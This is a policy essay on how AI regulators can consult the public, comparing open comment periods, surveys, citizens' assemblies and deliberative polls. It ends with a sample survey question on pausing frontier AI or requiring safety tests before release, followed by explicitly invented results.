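But law and expertise usually leave some choices open, and those choices depend on values. Suppose three more months of testing would catch a few more dangerous faults but delay a useful medical tool. Engineers can estimate both effects, but they have no special authority on which matters more. If nobody asks the public, officials and companies will decide based on their own values.

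Dreksler and colleagues warn that AI governance may lose legitimacy and effectiveness if it ignores what people think, and RAND's researchers thought cooperative bodies might seem more legitimate to Americans than purely national or private ones. In 2026 surveys described in Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?*, 80% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans thought it very or extremely important for news outlets to report majority opinion when Congress is about to vote on a law. This suggests people expect majority opinion to count, though the question was about Congress and the press, not regulators.

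Legitimacy is a reason for regulators to listen to the public, but they still have to follow the law and consider the evidence. Many people also want more expertise in regulation. In 2023, 63% of Americans thought government regulators understood new technologies too poorly to regulate them well, according to Dreksler and colleagues.

A pause is a hard case because it depends on both values and facts. The public can say how much risk it will accept, but experts have to estimate how dangerous the next models are, and they disagree. A regulator should publish the range of expert estimates before it asks people about a pause.

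### Who answers an open call for comments?

In February 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan, and by late April it had published 10,068 of them. The White House (2025) took this as a sign of "the deep interest Americans have in the future of AI". In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) went further and called the responses a representative snapshot of American opinion.

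IAPP's *AI in every home*, an analysis from an association of privacy professionals, counted 755 responses from organisations and more than 9,000 from individuals, nearly all of whom raised copyright. These individuals can't have been representative of the public, because a random sample of adults would hardly agree so closely on one topic. Writers and artists who feared for their income had a much stronger reason to respond than someone mildly worried about bioweapons.

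They had little influence despite their numbers. IAPP found that the final plan left out copyright, as well as the guardrails on high-risk uses that many organisations had asked for. It included investment in data centres and AI education, which organisations had frequently requested.

Some people asked for a halt even though no one had offered it as an option. Carvão and colleagues describe a group of 463 deeply sceptical responses, which called for legal protections, stricter regulation or even an end to further development. They also discarded 485 responses as unserious, off-topic or too vague, including one from a person who wrote that AI had no place in America's future. That was reasonable for a study of policy proposals, but a regulator who filtered comments the same way could discard some of the strongest opposition to AI because it didn't come with a plan.

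Carvão and colleagues sorted the comments with a language model. Two models they compared gave the same answer about 99% of the time on the type of organisation, but only about 85% of the time on the writer's outlook, so counts of opinions produced this way are rough. Government agencies have begun to sort comments this way too. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to classify commenters by whether they support a proposed rule. Agencies have a legal duty to make reasoned decisions, which is awkward if nobody can explain how the software classified the comments.

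Businesses are the largest group among those who send longer comments. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, gathered 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, probably including those on the Action Plan. After removing very short, duplicate and unusable comments, they had 2,664 left, 709 of them from businesses.

Comments from universities and civil society groups had more than twice as many citations as business comments of the same length. Citations are an imperfect measure of evidence, since a company can describe its own tests without citing anything. Still, if companies know more than others about AI, many of them are leaving that knowledge out of their public comments.

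Turnout is low in other countries too. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared consultations on AI in 2023 and 2024. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. Even Australia's figure is about two per 100,000 people. More than half of the Colombian responses came from academics. The American request contained nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few.

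Fake comments make the count even less useful. In 2025 an air quality agency in Southern California received 20,000 comments against a rule meant to encourage heat pumps over gas heaters, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026). Planning Magazine reports that the agency contacted about 175 of the senders. Five replied, and three of them had not sent a comment. Five replies are too few to estimate how many comments were fake, and the agency never established that AI had written them. The American tax agency can't reliably tell who is real either, according to Oliver's *The IRS Can't Tell Who's Real Anymore*.

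A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would give every federal agency a year to adopt a policy on mass and computer-generated comments. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) sensibly suggests that agencies count duplicate comments as a sign of how much the public cares, but not as independent technical evidence. But that count means little if an agency can't tell which senders are real, and a survey would better measure how much people care.

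### Surveys, citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

A representative survey collects the opinions of many people quickly. In a citizens' assembly, a few dozen people chosen by lot hear from experts over several days and write recommendations. In a deliberative poll, which lies between the two, several hundred people read a balanced briefing, talk in small groups and question experts, and the organisers compare their answers from before and after. A control group often answers the same questions without the discussion.

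| Method | Example on AI | Size and length | Main recommendations | Effect on policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative survey | University of Maryland, 2025 | 1,202 adults, about 20 minutes each | 79% favoured required tests for AI that makes important decisions about people | No federal requirement has followed |
| Citizens' assembly | French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 people, four days | 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and an independent audit body | Advisory only |
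| Deliberative poll | Taiwan, 2024 | 447 people, one day online | About 85% wanted large platforms to take responsibility and face fines | A related law passed within four months, but drafting had already begun |

Surveys reach the most people for the least effort, though few of those invited take part. The Program for Public Consultation reports a 7.9% response rate for the Maryland survey. An opinion piece in the Miami Herald criticizes surveys for averaging out differences between groups, which is a little unfair because pollsters can report each group separately. The more serious weakness is that a survey can't show what people would think after a day of arguing with each other.

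The Swiss assembly gave its members four days. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 volunteered to take part. A weighted lottery then picked 40 who roughly matched the population. The volunteers were better educated and less right-wing than the other respondents, and the lottery partly corrected this imbalance.

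The participants chose their own issues. They thought AI might be developing too fast for politics to keep up and wanted limits on how far it makes decisions by itself, yet none of their 20 proposals called for a pause or a slowdown. This is modest evidence that people who are free to propose anything tend to favor rules and institutions. But the participants may have thought a pause was pointless, because a Swiss pause would have little effect on developers in California or China.

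The host may also have influenced the results. The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, organised the assembly and helped pay for it, and one of its professors gave the opening lecture. One proposal was for lasting funding for AI research, with EPFL as the first example. The participants rated the organisers as very neutral, and they might have reached the same view with a different host. A regulator would still be wise to invite speakers from several institutions, including some who want AI development to stop.

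Taiwan's deliberative poll is the example people most readily cite for its effect on policy. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' page *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* describes how participants weighed self-regulation by large platforms against government oversight, a choice similar to that between company rules and binding standards. Audrey Tang, then digital minister, recalls sending 200,000 text messages to random numbers to find participants, and connects their views to later rules on fraudulent advertising. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* dates the event to 23 March 2024.

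The sequence of events only partly fits Tang's account. In May the cabinet approved fines for platforms that fail to help remove fraudulent content (Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024)), and the legislature passed the package two months later (Taipei Times, 2024). But the interior ministry was already drafting an anti-fraud law before the deliberation, as the Taipei Times (2024) reported on 22 March, the day before it took place.

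Most participants also agreed before they started talking. According to ministry figures quoted in Scrapbox's *2024/3台湾の熟義でプラットフォームに責任を求める声は減少している*, a page of personal notes, 85.5% favoured substantial fines for platforms that harm the integrity of information through AI after the discussion, down 4.4 points from nearly 90% beforehand. The poll did not create this consensus, but it probably gave the government useful political cover for a popular law.

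Colorado legislators removed duties from the state's AI act soon after members of the public had deliberated on them. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll in which 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado discussed the act. KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026) reports that by March 2026 a working group that included the Colorado Technology Association had recommended a new framework. The law that followed no longer requires companies that use AI for important decisions to assess its impact or keep a detailed risk policy, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

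Discussion may reduce support for a pause. The Swiss participants felt more favourable towards AI at the end than at the start. CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes an experiment in which people who learned about government uses of AI, such as in parole decisions, became more supportive of them. But neither was about frontier AI, and people who spent a day learning about the Hugging Face attack might become less favourable towards AI.

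For a rule on safety tests, a survey followed by a deliberative poll would probably be enough. An assembly suits broader questions with less urgent deadlines. An Irish parliamentary committee has recommended one on AI (Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)), and the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* argues for a permanent one in the UK, which would avoid having to set up a new one each time. California is trying a mixture, with an open questionnaire on AI and work followed by discussions among a smaller group that reflects the workforce (Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026)). The questionnaire closed in July, and the discussions were the next step (Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026)).

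### Designing the consultation

Whoever writes a consultation's questions has a lot of influence over the answers. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a November 2025 forum in which 503 people in the United States and India deliberated about AI agents. The forum involved Meta, Microsoft and four other companies. Participants preferred agents for low-risk tasks but were open to riskier ones with safeguards, such as asking the user before completing an action. Outside groups checked the briefing for balance, but the forum was about how to develop and deploy agents, a starting point that suits companies.

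Since 78% of American voters think large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy, a regulator should keep those companies from setting the consultation's agenda. A bill in the California Legislature would have officials choose the topics for the state's deliberations and bar outside funders from helping to choose. If the public chooses the topics, people may pick matters the regulator has no power over. The Swiss assembly, for example, asked for more money for sports clubs and scouts. A regulator could publish a draft list of questions and let a small, randomly selected panel add to it.

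That list should include a pause, or at least a condition that would stop a project. Only 21% of American voters chose a temporary ban over mandatory standards, but that is too many to leave out, and many of the others would accept a halt before AI becomes smarter than humans. Many regulators have no legal power to halt development, and people may feel cheated if they choose something the regulator can't deliver. A regulator without that power should say so and pass the result to the legislature. It can also consult on what it does control, such as what happens to a model that fails a test.

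Companies should supply evidence and comment on drafts, while the regulator makes the decisions. This fits the 62% to 24% preference for government-led standards without shutting companies out. In 2023, according to Dreksler and colleagues, 56% of Americans opposed letting companies determine AI standards on their own, but majorities wanted companies, agencies, universities and others to have at least a moderate role in setting ethical standards. Officials might write a test that doesn't work, so independent experts can do the drafting, as they did for the EU Code of Practice. When a company calls a test unworkable, the regulator should ask for the data behind the claim, because Tran and colleagues found little evidence in business comments.

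Independent testing is one of the most popular ideas, with 72% of American adults wanting it. In the Swiss survey, 57% had high trust in universities and research institutes to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. Since few qualified testers are free of ties to developers, a consultation on testing should cover who chooses the testers and who pays them. If developers paid into a common fund and the regulator assigned the tester, testers would have less to gain from being lenient.

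In a Fox News poll, 77% of registered voters called federal action on AI extremely or very urgent, but short consultations favour organisations with staff to spare. Colombia gave people nine days to comment on its AI roadmap and published the final version six days later, with the draft's structure and content intact. Australia allowed two months, held roundtables and a virtual town hall, and then took more than five months to respond. A regulator could set the final date at the outset, allow two months for comments on the first draft and less for later ones, and prepare a fallback rule in case the talks stall. It should save time mostly by doing its own work faster rather than by giving the public less time to comment.

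A regulator should publish company submissions and a log of its meetings with companies, including what each company asked for. Secrecy would confirm many people's suspicions, since 43% of American adults think regulations drafted by the industry are mainly for the companies' benefit. This openness isn't always the practice now. Tran and colleagues had to file freedom of information requests for 146 comments. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) summarises more than 60 submissions without attributing them to their contributors, so readers can't tell which company, if any, got what it asked for. The regulator can withhold details that are trade secrets or would help someone misuse a model, as long as it marks and explains each gap.

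Finally, people need to see what their comments changed. Aaronson and Moreno cite a finding that only 32% of people across the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, think their government would be likely to adopt opinions from a public consultation. The California report is a better model because it explained how the feedback was used. The Australian government also matched concerns to actions, such as setting up a temporary expert group.

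A regulator's reply to comments can still be an empty formality. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Love of 854 federal rules, in which about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Many comments don't deserve a change, but Love argues that agencies also acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court. In a useful reply, the regulator would list the main objections and explain what it changed in response to each, or why it changed nothing. If the final rule departs from what most survey respondents wanted, the regulator should explain that too.

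### A question about safety tests before release

Suppose a regulator is considering mandatory safety tests for the most powerful models before their release. It could put this question to 2,000 adults from a randomly recruited panel:

> Some companies are building AI systems more powerful than any available today. Which of these approaches would you prefer for the next two years?

| Option | Supporters say | Critics say |
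|---|---|---|
| Companies stop building more powerful systems until safety tests are in force | This prevents harm that nobody can yet test for | This delays benefits, and other countries may continue |
| Companies keep building more powerful systems, but the law limits how fast | This leaves time to find problems | A speed limit is hard to define and enforce |
| Companies keep building, but may release only systems that pass tests the government writes | Companies can't write the tests to suit themselves | Officials may not know enough to write good tests |
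| Companies keep building, but may release only systems that pass tests the government and companies write together, with the government settling disagreements | This uses what companies know | Companies may weaken the tests |
| No new rules, so only existing laws apply | Companies can innovate freely, and courts can deal with harm | Courts may act too late |

Each respondent would see the five options in a random order, followed by "not sure". The wording avoids "ban", "guardrails" and "effective" because each could favour one side. A group that campaigns for a pause and an industry association should both check the arguments before anyone answers, as people from opposing sides did in the Maryland surveys.

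The question splits supporters of tests between two options, so a pause could be the most popular single answer even if most people preferred tests. The regulator should therefore also ask for a second choice. People who want a pause may care just as much as supporters of tests about who writes them, so a follow-up should put that question to all respondents.

Here are two invented results:

| Answer | Result A | Result B |
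|---|---|---|
| Pause | 14% | 31% |
| Slowdown | 17% | 22% |
| Government-written tests | 34% | 15% |
| Jointly written tests | 21% | 18% |
| No new rules | 6% | 5% |
| Not sure | 8% | 9% |

If weighting reduced precision as much as it did in Annenberg's randomly recruited panel, 2,000 respondents would give about the same precision as 1,190 unweighted ones. In result A, the 13-point lead of government-written over jointly written tests would have a margin of error of about 4 points, so the regulator could treat it as real. In result B, the 3-point lead of jointly written tests would have a margin of slightly more than 3 points, so the regulator should treat it as a tie.

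After result A, the regulator could go ahead with release tests and write the first draft with its own experts. Companies would comment on the published draft rather than help write it. Most of the consultation could then focus on what the tests should cover. Since 31% wanted a pause or a slowdown, the regulator should still ask what kind of failure would require a company to stop training a model, not just delay its release.

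Under Result B, the regulator would need an extra stage of consultation before drafting anything. A bare majority, 53%, would want development to stop or slow down, so the regulator would first have to consult on whether companies may keep building while it writes the tests. It would need evidence on enforcement and on what foreign developers would do. A deliberative poll could show whether people still support a pause after spending a day hearing both sides. To settle who writes the tests, the regulator would have to rely on answers to the follow-up question, because the main question would not cover this.

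If the regulator had no power to order a pause, it would have to refer that choice to the legislature, and the second choices of people who wanted a pause would become important. If two thirds of them named government-written tests, support for such tests would rise from 15% to about 36%, twice the original figure for jointly written tests. The regulator could then start on strict release tests while legislators debated the pause.
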